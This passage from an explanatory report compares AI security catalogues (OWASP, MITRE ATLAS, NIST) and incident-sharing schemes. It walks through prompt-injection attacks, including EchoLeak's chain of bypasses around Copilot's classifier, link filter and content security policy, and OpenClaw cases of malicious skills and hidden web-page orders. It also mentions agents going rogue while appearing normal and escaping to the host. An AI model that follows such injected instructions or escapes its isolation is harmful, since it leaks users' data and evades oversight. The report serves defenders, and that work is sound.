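| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False or malicious information in the agent's memory affects later decisions |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker reads, alters or fakes messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One agent's error spreads through the systems connected to it |
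| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person trusts the agent too much and approves something harmful |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose while appearing to work normally |

The two lists overlap. An attacker who hijacks an agent's goal will often do it through prompt injection, and ASI03 is hard to separate from Excessive Agency when an agent has more permissions than it needs. The Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption entries in the 2026 LLM list refer readers to the agentic list. A company with a customer-service chatbot that can issue refunds should probably read both.

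### Inside an entry

Each entry in the LLM list describes a risk, gives common examples, recommends ways to prevent it and works through attack scenarios. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* is a useful example because it also shows how the lists deal with a risk that has no complete fix.

The description traces the damage to functions the system doesn't need, permissions it doesn't need, or too much freedom to act without asking anyone. For this entry, it matters little whether the model produced a bad output because an attacker injected instructions or because it made a mistake after an ambiguous request. The entry gives separate examples of each cause. In one, a tool that only has to read from a database logs in with an account that can also change or delete records.

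In one scenario, a personal assistant summarises a user's incoming email. The developer has given it a mail extension that can send messages as well as read them. An attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions, which lead the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

The entry recommends eight preventive steps, and most of them apply to this case. The developer could choose an extension that only reads mail, which removes the unnecessary function. The developer could connect to the mail service with read-only permission, so that attempts to send mail fail. Or the assistant could draft messages and leave the user to send them. The project's website gives a similar example of an application that must get the user's approval before publishing the social media posts it writes.

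Another step is complete mediation, in which the system that receives a request, such as a mail server, checks every request against its own rules instead of leaving the decision to the model. This matters because an attacker who can prompt a model to send an email can probably also get it to approve the email.

The entry lists monitoring and rate limits separately because they reduce the damage without preventing the attack. For example, an attacker could still send five messages an hour through an assistant limited to that rate.

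Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the general approach. He argued to ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could leave a company less secure. This may be true of an agent that fixes software, but it is a poor reason to let an email summariser send email.

### The threat intelligence initiative

Besides the Top 10 lists, which describe types of risk, the project has an AI Threat Intelligence and Response initiative that follows actual attacks. Its charter, on OWASP's *AI Threat Intelligence and Response* page, starts from the shortage of useful data on how attackers use language models to write exploits, the code or commands that take advantage of a vulnerability. The group set out to study "day-one" vulnerabilities, which have just become public and many organisations haven't yet fixed, and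 to include models without ethical guardrails in the research. Because this research concerns attacks that use AI, it is closer to conventional threat intelligence than to ATLAS, which catalogues attacks on AI.

That page lists Bryan Nakayama and Rachel James as leads and an open meeting every Monday. A second OWASP page for the same initiative lists Sonu Kumar and Jason Ross as leads and a meeting every other Thursday. Nakayama's biography on OWASP's *AI Threat Intelligence* page also describes him as a co-lead, which is some reason to prefer the first version. Anyone who wants to bring the group a report should check the calendar first.

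The group's deepfake guide advises organisations to rely on strong basic security because tools for detecting deepfakes are still immature. For example, if a caller who sounds like an executive asks for a money transfer, staff could call the executive back on a known number. The group has also produced an incident response guide for generative AI.

The project also publishes round-ups of recent exploits, and OWASP's *Initiatives* page lists one for each of the first three quarters of 2026. The second-quarter edition covers six cases in which attackers exploited AI integrations, coding tools and browser agents. Readers can use these round-ups to learn how attacks work, but not to judge how common they are, since the editors choose the cases.

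The exploit research began in June 2024. The first paper tested whether models including GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek R1 could exploit known vulnerabilities, to find out how useful the models were in practice. Those models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to what attackers can get from AI today.

A second study, *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0*, compared attacks on live targets by a person guiding a model with attacks by an autonomous agent working alone. It examined how often each approach succeeded, how much human effort and money it took, and where the models' guardrails got in the way. Both approaches reduced the expertise an attacker needed, but still required some. The autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while human-guided attacks could be quieter. This suggests that a defender who watches for bursts of repeated failed attempts is more likely to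 catch an agent working alone than a person using a model carefully.

### The AI Exchange and AIVSS

OWASP's AI Exchange, founded by Rob van der Veer, is separate from the GenAI Security Project. It maintains a long online guide to AI threats and the controls against them. The guide covers AI in general, including the classifiers and prediction systems that the LLM list leaves out, and doesn't rank the threats. Its contributors also supply material for international and European standards. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security References* lists the GenAI project's Top 10s alongside ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy as overviews of AI threats, and links to a mapping between the Exchange and joint guidelines from British and American government agencies. The Exchange may be more useful than a Top 10 to someone writing a company-wide policy, though a developer with little time would do better with the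 list.

Neither the lists nor the Exchange gives a severity score for a particular flaw in a particular system. The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is OWASP's attempt at one. It builds on CVSS, the standard system for rating ordinary software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. A 2025 draft, version 0.5, calculated the score like this:

AIVSS = ((CVSS + AARS) ÷ 2) × threat multiplier

The Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS) is the sum of a system's scores on ten features that could make a flaw more dangerous, such as autonomy, tool use and memory. The assessor scores each feature 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier depends on whether attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw.

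Suppose the flaw in the email assistant has a CVSS score of 8.0. The assistant gets 1 for five of the features, 0.5 for three and 0 for two, which makes 6.5. With a threat multiplier of 1, the result is (8.0 + 6.5) ÷ 2 = 7.25. (These inputs are invented.)

The result is lower than the flaw's CVSS score of 8.0, even though the system is fairly agentic. Because the draft formula takes an average, the agentic features raise the score only when AARS is higher than CVSS. If a flaw has a CVSS score of 9.5, the formula would lower it for almost any agent, which seems wrong for a scoring method meant to capture the extra danger of agents. An unofficial wiki page, *OWASP*, lists version 0.8 as under community review, so anyone who shares an AIVSS score should say which version produced it.

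### Do sponsors shape the lists?

The project began taking sponsors in November 2024. The first 11 included Lakera, HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks and Snyk, all of which sell security products. In September 2026, F5 and WitnessAI joined at the Gold level, and Evoke Security and Mondoo joined at Silver. In its 2024 announcement, OWASP told prospective sponsors that they could improve their reputation as thought leaders and gain insight into industry trends. The project also runs a directory of AI security products. A company could therefore sponsor the project, send employees to help write an entry and then sell a product for the risk the entry describes.

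Scott Clinton, the project's co-chair, said in the same announcement that sponsorship helps the project keep providing "open and neutral resources". OWASP also points out that expert volunteers do the research and that the results are free to use under open licences. These licences let critics read and reuse the documents, but they don't show who influenced the content. Volunteers also have employers, which in Wilson's case is a security company.

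The content of the lists is better evidence. Most of the advice under Excessive Agency costs little and requires no new product. For example, a developer can remove the send function or ask for read-only access. The 2026 edition mainly recommends limiting what a fooled model can reach, which a company can often do with its existing access controls.

The ranking is harder to judge. Excessive Agency rose to third in 2026, and in OWASP's announcement Michael Bargury of the agent-security company Zenity said that companies can use the ranking to decide where to start. He also said that this was the risk on which the experts' views most clearly matched the incident record. If so, commercial interest isn't needed to explain the rise. The incident data is a partial check on voters' interests and fears, but it carries only a quarter of the weight, and the project designed the categories used to sort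 it. Publishing the votes by type of employer would be a better check, because readers could see whether people who sell agent security ranked Excessive Agency higher than people who only use agents.

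## How do the ATLAS and OWASP catalogues fit together?

ATLAS and OWASP often cover the same attack but classify it differently. An ATLAS technique is something an attacker does, while an entry in an OWASP Top 10 is a risk in an application, written so that a developer can reduce it. Two other systems also describe these attacks. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a particular product, and NIST's taxonomy defines classes of attack and groups them by the attacker's goal. A team that treats these four systems as versions of one list will lose information whenever it translates between them.

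### EchoLeak in four catalogues

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can use a company's emails and documents to answer questions. An attacker could steal internal data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft. Aim released the details that June, after Microsoft had fixed it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

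*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past several defences in a row. The email contained instructions that evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts and led Copilot to put private data into a web address. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it missed those in reference-style Markdown, which gives a link's address separately from its text. The address was for an image, which the user's software fetched automatically, so the request carried the data out without a click. A content security policy, which limits where a page may load content from, should have blocked the request, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams proxy that could pass the request on to the attacker.

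The CVE record, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces, contains very little of this. Its summary is one sentence about an AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The record classes the flaw as CWE-74, a broad category of injection flaws in a public list of software weaknesses. It lists no affected version and marks Copilot as a service that only the vendor hosts. Customers had no update to install because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers.

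The table compares the four descriptions. The ATLAS technique names are MITRE's, but the choice of ATLAS, OWASP and NIST entries is unofficial.

| Catalogue | Entries that fit EchoLeak | Facts they keep | Facts they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2025-32711 | The product, its maker and the general type of flaw | The email, the hidden instructions and the way the data got out |
| ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect; Data from AI Services; LLM Response Rendering | What the attacker did at each step | The product, which of its defences failed and whether there is a fix |
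| OWASP LLM list | Prompt Injection; Sensitive Information Disclosure; Improper Output Handling | Which weaknesses a developer should work on | The product, the order of events and the attacker's route |
| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015); Compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039) | The attacker's goal, and that the attacker controlled something the model read | The product, the order of events and the failed defences |

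Some of these choices are debatable. Improper Output Handling fits because the application displayed the model's answer, including the image, without checking it well enough. NIST's NISTAML.039 covers a model that leaks private information from restricted resources it can reach, which matches the data EchoLeak exposed. But under a different heading, Leaking information from user interactions (NISTAML.036), Vassilev and colleagues mention Markdown images as a way of getting data out. Two analysts could reasonably choose different identifiers if one starts from the stolen data and the other from the image.

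None of the entries mentions the Teams proxy, although Microsoft needed to know about it to close that route. An ATLAS case study could mention the proxy in the text of a step, but a reader who searched by technique wouldn't find it. The omission matters less to defenders at other companies, because the proxy is specific to Microsoft and they need to know the general method, which can work elsewhere.

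The CVE has the opposite problem, because it covers only Copilot. In Aim's account of the discovery, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) warns that other chatbots and agents that retrieve documents may have similar flaws. The developer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on that account in a post with the same title, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks on a dozen earlier products. A company that runs one of those products would learn nothing useful from checking whether CVE-2025-32711 applies to it.

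Willison explains that a system is at risk of data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". The idea is useful because removing any one of the three stops the theft, but the combination is hard to see in a list of separate techniques or risks. Lumenova AI (2026), a vendor, claims that most enterprise agents have all three from their first day. This is as much a sales argument as a finding, but an assistant that reads email and can load web content clearly has all three.

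Aim also named the method "LLM Scope Violation", a term for attacks that manipulate a model into leaking information from outside its intended context. The name describes the failure well, but it overlaps with indirect prompt injection and gives defenders another term to match with existing ones.

### Why the mappings are many-to-many

EchoLeak is a single CVE that maps to several ATLAS techniques and several OWASP risks. A single technique or risk can also map to several attacks. ATLAS has a case study of a different attack on the same assistant, "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider". Zenity Labs describes a user asking Copilot for a supplier's bank details and the attacker injecting a fraudulent answer.

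Both attacks use prompt injection against Copilot, but the bank-details attack doesn't need to steal any data. It involves Misinformation in OWASP's catalogue and is an integrity violation in NIST's, whereas EchoLeak involves Sensitive Information Disclosure and is a privacy compromise. The ATLAS technique for prompt injection can't have a single counterpart in either catalogue, because the counterpart depends on what the attacker does after the injection.

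The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection under three attacker goals: making a system unavailable, corrupting its output and compromising privacy. It lists direct prompt injection under those three and a fourth, misuse, in which someone gets a model to do things its developer has restricted.

Some entries have no counterpart in the other catalogue. ATLAS's Consumer Hardware technique, which the Shanghai fraudsters used, doesn't describe a risk in an application. OWASP's Misinformation entry includes wrong answers that no attacker caused, which don't belong in a catalogue of attacker techniques. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude that kind of inaccuracy from their taxonomy.

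Mappings also go out of date when OWASP renumbers its risks. A 2025 spreadsheet that links EchoLeak to "LLM05" without giving the year now points to Data and Model Poisoning instead of Improper Output Handling.

### What goes wrong when a team counts coverage

Suppose a team plans its defences with the OWASP list and then reports its progress against ATLAS. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the team links Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure to four ATLAS techniques each. Two techniques appear in both groups, so the two risks involve six techniques in total. If the team's only control works against one of the shared techniques, the team can tick both OWASP entries and report 100% coverage, even though it has covered only one of the six techniques, or about 17%.

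EchoLeak shows how this could happen. Microsoft had a classifier for injected prompts, so a reviewer with a checklist could have ticked Prompt Injection before Aim found the flaw. The tick would have correctly shown that a control existed, but not whether an email could get past it.

The same mistake is possible in the other direction. A developer who stops a chatbot from loading outside images blocks one technique for getting data out. Sensitive Information Disclosure remains a risk, because the chatbot might still show a confidential document to an employee who shouldn't see it.

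An OWASP list has ten entries, while EC-Council counts 170 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS, which makes a simple conversion look even less sensible. Counting techniques directly can also mislead. In a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, the MITRE centre where Sundar directs research describes how high coverage of ATT&CK techniques can mask gaps in "implementation coverage". A team might detect one way of carrying out a technique and miss the others.

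### Would two analysts choose the same entries?

A page on CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) from Aviatrix, a cloud security company, shows how a mapping can go wrong. It lists the technique User Execution: Malicious Link, which covers attacks where the victim clicks a link, although EchoLeak was notable because nobody had to click. It also lists AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory, but the attack chain in Reddy and Gujral runs from one email to one automatic image request and doesn't depend on the assistant's long-term memory.

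Aviatrix also describes the flaw as "exploited in the wild". But CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" in an assessment included in GCVE's copy of the CVE record. CISA recorded this on 14 June 2025, three days after the record came out, so it doesn't rule out a later attack. Whether the flaw was exploited in the wild would affect its maturity level in ATLAS. The accounts by Aim and by Reddy and Gujral support grading EchoLeak as Demonstrated, not Realized.

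One doubtful page is not a measure of how often analysts disagree. To measure that, researchers could ask several analysts to map the same incidents independently and then compare their choices. They would have to allow for chance, because most techniques don't apply to any given incident and two analysts will agree on a lot of easy "no" answers. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, does this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

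If two analysts agreed on 90% of their choices and would have agreed on 80% by chance, kappa would be (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, meaning they achieved only half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A low kappa would make it risky to compare companies by the techniques they report, since some of the differences would come from the analysts.

### The complaint about fragmented guidance

Defenders have many more than four catalogues to choose from. The OWASP AI Exchange's references page lists 17 overviews of AI security threats, four of them from OWASP itself. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the guidance as fragmented, with each framework offering a partial solution. Among other things, it criticizes ATLAS and the OWASP lists for their limited coverage of agents and of harmful content that results from attacks. MITRE has since added agent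 techniques, which weakens the point about agents. Cisco proposes its own framework, which may fill some gaps but also gives defenders another document to reconcile with the others.

In April 2026 several of the organisations that write this guidance agreed to coordinate it. They formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) at a forum that the OWASP AI Exchange convened with the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The announcement carried by GlobeNewswire (2026) names seven founding participants:

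- OWASP
- the SANS Institute
- NIST
- the Cloud Security Alliance
- the Center for Internet Security
- the Coalition for Secure AI
- the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning

The founders initially planned to set up a shared platform for exchanging information about the scope and timing of their work. They would also agree on operating principles, including how to admit new members, and on common definitions of safety, security and risk. They would coordinate on GitHub, a site for collaborative software projects, under OWASP's principles of openness, fairness and integrity.

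Vassilev and colleagues use "risk" for a measure that combines how much an event threatens something with how severe the outcome would be. OWASP calls prompt injection a risk, but in NIST's vocabulary it is a class of attack. A manager who asks two teams for their "top AI risks" could therefore get a list of attacks from one and a list of possible losses from the other.

The announcement overstates the evidence that fragmentation causes harm. It says the harm "shows up as real incidents" and cites SANS research in which 60% of organizations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats and 27% reported breaches linked to such gaps. Those figures are about skills, which a team could lack even if everyone agreed on a single framework, and conflicting guidance might cause few breaches. Rob T. Lee of SANS gives more direct support, based on experience rather than measurement,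 when he reports that students get different answers about which framework to follow.

Having several catalogues is also partly reasonable. A customer can learn from EchoLeak's CVE that Microsoft had a flaw, a tester can use the ATLAS techniques to reproduce the method, and a developer can use the OWASP entries to design against it. A merged catalogue would have to keep all of this information or make somebody's job harder. Rob van der Veer of the AI Exchange seems to recognise this, since he said that MOSAIC is meant "not to build another framework" but to connect the existing ones.

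### OpenCRE as a shared index

When MOSAIC began, the AI Exchange introduced a shared taxonomy for making those connections. The taxonomy is on OpenCRE, an open-source platform, and links terms, controls and concepts across the participating standards. A beta version was available at the time of the announcement, and the AI Exchange also uses the links in the reference sections of its own guide.

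A shared index saves catalogue editors a lot of work. Mapping seven catalogues directly to one another takes 21 mappings (*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 for *n* catalogues). If each catalogue maps only to a shared set of topics, seven mappings are enough, and an editor who publishes a new edition has to update one mapping instead of six.

However, two entries that link to the same topic may not mean the same thing. Suppose OWASP's Prompt Injection and ATLAS's technique for indirect prompt injection both link to a topic called "prompt injection". A developer who follows the links from ATLAS to OWASP will arrive at an entry that also covers direct injection. The links are useful for finding further reading, but a team that treated each one as proof of coverage would repeat the counting mistake. Adding labels such as "broader than" and "overlaps with" and recording the edition of each catalogue would help.

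The announcement does not name MITRE among the founders. This is a significant gap for a group that wants to connect AI security standards, though the open membership rules allow MITRE to join. MITRE's data is public, so volunteers could link to ATLAS without MITRE's help, but they would have to keep up with the monthly ATLAS releases themselves. MITRE does work with at least one of the founders. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that a MITRE employee co-wrote NIST's October 2026 design principles for managing agents' identities.

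### What NIST's new draft changes

NIST released Special Publication 2400-102, a draft replacement for its 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, on 9 November 2026. Vassilev and colleagues kept the title and the general structure, which arranges attacks by type of machine learning, stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The main change is the attention to agents. The 2025 edition has separate indexes for attacks on predictive and generative AI, but only a short section on agents. That section treats them mostly as generative systems vulnerable to familiar attacks, with the added danger that a hijacked agent can run code or send out data. In its announcement, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them. The draft adds an index of agentic attacks alongside its general one, which should make it easier to cite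 an attack on an agent precisely.

The draft also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". Biometric Update attributes the change to a September 2026 executive order that sets terminology for federal agencies. The new term doesn't limit the taxonomy to systems more capable than people, but it could cause problems for people who search for the older wording or match terms automatically. MOSAIC's members may have to add the new term to their list of definitions.

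NIST could still change details in response to comments. Until the final version is out, anyone who records an incident under an identifier such as NISTAML.015 should note that the identifier comes from the 2025 edition.

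## How does a report of an attack reach other defenders?

An organisation that wants to warn others about an attack on its AI system can send MITRE a case study to publish in ATLAS, or it can report the incident privately. Anyone can read a published case study. MITRE removes the identifying details from a private report and passes the rest to a group of organisations it trusts. Security software can import ATLAS's public records, so defenders may receive them without visiting the website.

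### From a submission to a public case study

A contributor describes the attack as a series of steps in a file, then uploads it to the ATLAS website for an automatic format check and a review by MITRE. The MITRE ATLAS developer instructions include code for running the same format check, so a company can find a missing field before submitting.

MITRE includes both criminal attacks and researchers' demonstrations in ATLAS. For ATT&CK, it requires evidence that real adversaries have used a technique, and excludes laboratory proofs of concept and methods that only red teams have tried. Defenders can therefore learn about an attack from ATLAS before any criminal uses it, but they need to check the maturity level to see what kind of evidence supports an entry.

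The ShadowRay case shows that the public route could be slow in 2024. Ray is open-source software that spreads AI workloads across many computers. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) explains that one of Ray's interfaces ran jobs without checking who had sent them. Security scans missed the problem because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. Over seven months, unknown attackers used it to steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

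MITRE added the case to ATLAS that autumn. Colter and colleagues put the cost to the machines' owners at almost $1 billion, while Liaghati and Baker (2024), who led ATLAS and MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, put it at over $1 billion. They date their estimate to March 2024 and cite the security company Oligo, which had already published its findings on the campaign. The ATLAS record therefore came about six months after the estimate. A company running Ray would have needed to follow Oligo to learn of the attacks in time, but the ATLAS record is still useful to someone designing a similar system.

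### The AI Incident Sharing initiative

Many victims won't want to publish a case study under their own name. In October 2024, after two years of smaller-scale sharing within the ATLAS community, MITRE (2024) launched the AI Incident Sharing initiative to collect protected reports of attacks and accidents. Anyone can submit a report through a public website, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of the group that receives other people's reports. MITRE's wording doesn't guarantee membership, although IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* describes it as something organisations get in exchange for a report.

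Colter and colleagues name four kinds of information that the initiative collects. The table gives an example of each from an invented incident, in which an email assistant follows hidden instructions and forwards private messages to an attacker.

| Kind of information | In the email assistant case | How it could help a recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Affected AI artifacts | The model and its version | Check whether it uses the same model |
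| Affected system and users | An assistant that can read and send mail for office staff | Look for similar permissions in its own assistants |
| Attacker | The address that received the messages | Search its outgoing mail for the address |
| Detection | An alert about unusual forwarding | Set up the same alert |

Christina Liaghati told IT Brew that MITRE kept the number of required fields small to make reporting easier. In *Position*, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) draw partly on interviews with experts to propose collecting more detail than MITRE's scheme does, including the system's intended purpose, its supply chain and the security measures already in place. They argue that many weaknesses in AI models are already well known, but that defenders don't know enough about how attackers exploit them in practice. A report stating only that someone used prompt injection would therefore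 add little.

A long form may put people off, and a short one may produce reports that nobody can use. MITRE could ask for a few facts at first and follow up on the reports that look important. Following up would work only if the victim had kept the evidence. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), from a workshop on AI incidents held that May, includes an abstract by James Perry of CrowdStrike, who describes AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged. In another abstract, Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity warns that investigations of AI agents fail unless, before the incident, the company captured what it needs to reproduce events. If the email assistant's owner never logged what the assistant read, the owner cannot include the hidden instructions in a report.

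According to Liaghati and Baker, an organisation shares its report under a data sharing agreement, and MITRE stores it in a protected database. MITRE can then anonymise the data for the trusted group and combine reports to show trends. In October 2024, they described the dashboard for those trends as a "notional" concept.

Anonymising a report takes more than deleting the company's name. Anyone told about a $77 million fraud against a city tax office that used face recognition could probably identify Shanghai. MITRE could describe the victim as "a public body" and leave out the amount, but another tax office would then be less likely to see that the case applied to it. The context that Bieringer and colleagues want would often identify the victim.

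There appears to be no published figure for how many incidents organisations have submitted. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report* lists 52 research projects and more than 1,100 researchers, and it invites readers to use the incident platform, but it doesn't give the number of incidents reported there. MITRE's launch announcement doesn't name the organisations that receive the reports. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members get a steady supply of new cases or almost none.

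The initiative was a response to a shortage of first-hand reports. In June 2024, Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and related flaws. Most relied on research papers and media reports, three took direct submissions, and only one, with 32 entries, used anonymous reports. Nearly two years later, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University still listed reliance on second-hand accounts among the field's problems in her abstract for the NIST workshop. Protected reports could have helped MITRE's members without changing what outside researchers can see, so her finding doesn't show that the initiative has failed.

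### Other places to send a report

The US cybersecurity agency CISA also takes voluntary reports of AI incidents through a web form. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) explains how the agency coordinates the response with members of its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group of government agencies and companies. For a victim that needs help during an attack, reporting to CISA may be more useful than writing a case study.

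Developers of the most advanced models exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities through a separate channel run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority. Reporting usually goes one way, so a company that has told its regulator about an attack has not necessarily warned other potential targets.

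Someone reporting to several bodies may have to describe the same incident several times. A proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, would define common data elements for AI incident reports. Slides published by NIST show that the project has analysed CVE and ATLAS, along with reporting schemes for medical devices and consumer products. Common data elements would save victims work, but each body would still need its own rules about who sees the information reported.

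### The Secure AI project

The incident sharing initiative is part of the Secure AI project, which began in June 2024. Members of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense fund the research, and the Center makes the results public. Secure AI's first 16 collaborators included Microsoft, the chip maker Intel, several banks and FS-ISAC, the information sharing and analysis center through which financial companies exchange threat intelligence.

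The May 2026 list also has 16 names, but only ten are the same. BlueRock, Cato Networks, the Cloud Security Alliance, FS-ISAC, HiddenLayer and Intel are no longer on it. Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank, Siemens and Sopra Steria have joined. The Center's impact report gives 17 members for 2025 and calls Secure AI its largest project so far. The loss of FS-ISAC could matter more than that of a single company, because an ISAC can pass what it learns to all its members, including smaller companies that couldn't join a research project themselves.

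Much of what members contributed in 2024 was already public. Booz Allen Hamilton gathered material on membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a record was in a model's training data. Verizon pointed to an X user who posts jailbreaks for new models. HiddenLayer's researchers had hidden malware in an open-source image recognition model. Colter and colleagues don't present any of these as an incident at the contributor's own company. Collecting this material is useful, but defenders could have found it without a protected channel.

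Sundar (2025), in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, made faster sharing of anonymised incidents one of the project's four aims for that year. Cunningham and Dotter, reporting results to May 2026, list the project's additions to ATLAS and say it helped produce the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, but they don't mention the incident sharing platform. The project's progress on private sharing is therefore much harder to judge than its public output.

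### How records move between machines

A large company may receive more threat intelligence than its staff can copy by hand. STIX lets programs exchange it as objects of different types. An attack pattern describes a technique, a course of action describes a mitigation, and an indicator describes something to search for. Relationship objects connect them, for example by recording that a mitigation works against a particular technique. A program can send several objects together in a bundle.

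MITRE bases its incident reports on STIX 2.1. Its STIX version of ATLAS follows the same data model as ATT&CK, so tools written for one catalogue should need few changes to read the other. Acquire Public AI Artifacts, the technique whose ATLAS record appeared earlier, could look like this in STIX:

```json
{
  "type": "attack-pattern",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "attack-pattern--7b0e6c1a-3d52-4f7e-9a41-5c8d2e90b6f3",
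  "created": "2021-05-13T00:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-05-27T00:00:00.000Z",
  "name": "Acquire Public AI Artifacts",
  "kill_chain_phases": [
    {
      "kill_chain_name": "mitre-atlas",
      "phase_name": "resource-development"
    }
  ],
  "external_references": [
    {
      "source_name": "mitre-atlas",
      "external_id": "AML.T0002"
    }
  ],
  "object_marking_refs": [
    "marking-definition--613f2e26-407d-48c7-9eca-b8e91df99dc9"
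  ]
}
```

This example is simplified, and the object's own identifier is invented. The "kill chain" field gives the tactic, and the external reference gives the ATLAS number that people would cite. The last field points to a standard label that puts no limit on sharing.

TAXII is a protocol for exchanging STIX objects over the web. A TAXII server arranges objects in collections and can control who has access to each collection. An ISAC could keep one collection for the public and another for its members. A member's software can request everything added since it last connected and import the new objects automatically.

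Companies can also import ATLAS data without TAXII. ThreatQuotient's *MITRE ATLAS CDF Guide v1.0.0* describes an add-on for a commercial threat intelligence platform, with one feed for ATLAS techniques and another for case studies. ThreatQuotient recommends adding a GitHub access token if a feed hits rate limits, so the add-on evidently downloads at least some of its data from GitHub. GitHub allows 60 requests an hour without a token and 5,000 with one.

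MISP, the open-source sharing platform, has a collection of the ATLAS techniques in its own format, with MITRE credited as the author. Each entry has an ATLAS identifier, a tactic and a link to the technique's page, and sub-techniques also link to their parent technique. An analyst who records an attack in MISP can attach the relevant technique, and other users can then find the attack by searching for that technique. Programs should match records by identifier rather than name, because the outdated copy of the collection still has the old name for AML.T0002, "Acquire Public ML Artifacts".

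People sharing a record also need to say how widely recipients may share it. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) provides labels for this and is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
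| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Suppose a company finds a prompt that makes a popular assistant leak files. It could share the prompt as TLP:AMBER while the vendor works on a fix, so that recipients can protect themselves and their clients. Afterwards, it could relabel the prompt TLP:CLEAR. The STIX example uses the marking for TLP:WHITE, the older name for TLP:CLEAR. A label doesn't encrypt the prompt or stop a recipient from forwarding it, so the system depends on trust, or on an agreement like the one MITRE uses for incident reports.

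### The OpenClaw investigation

In early 2026, MITRE investigated attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act across a user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. Its report, which Sundar released on 9 February, covers four cases and links them to ATLAS techniques.

| Case | What researchers found or showed | Days until MITRE's report |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January, AML.CS0048 | Hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces were open to the internet, exposing credentials and giving an attacker control of the agent | 15 |
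| 26 January, AML.CS0049 | A "skill", or add-on, with a hidden malicious prompt could run code on the user's system | 14 |
| 1 February, AML.CS0050 | One click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings and let an attacker run commands on the user's computer | 8 |
| 3 February, AML.CS0051 | Instructions hidden in a web page could make the agent keep taking orders from a remote server | 6 |

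Researchers, not victims, supplied all four. The last came from the security company HiddenLayer, one of Secure AI's original collaborators. The exposed interfaces belonged to real users, so that case went beyond a laboratory test, but MITRE doesn't describe a criminal using any of the four methods.

This makes some of MITRE's conclusions too strong. In the announcement, Sundar said the team had identified the "chokepoint techniques" that adversaries rely on, and the post's title uses the word "likeliest". The most common techniques across the four cases were prompt injection, getting the agent to use its tools, and changing its configuration. Those are sensible places to start defending an agent, but the four cases were demonstrations and only show what researchers chose to try. Criminals might prefer something less inventive, such as looking for interfaces left open.

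MITRE reported finding seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". One was probably Escape to Host, which MITRE added to ATLAS that month and which involves breaking out of an agent's isolated environment. MITRE also said that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used in attacks elsewhere. Since a technique unique to OpenClaw can't have been seen elsewhere, the second statement may refer to the report's full list of techniques, not only the new ones.

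For most techniques, the report suggests mitigations, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent acts or restricting the tools it can use after reading untrusted content. Three rows say "Still Under Investigation" instead:

- User Execution: Malicious Link
- Modify AI Agent Configuration
- Escape to Host

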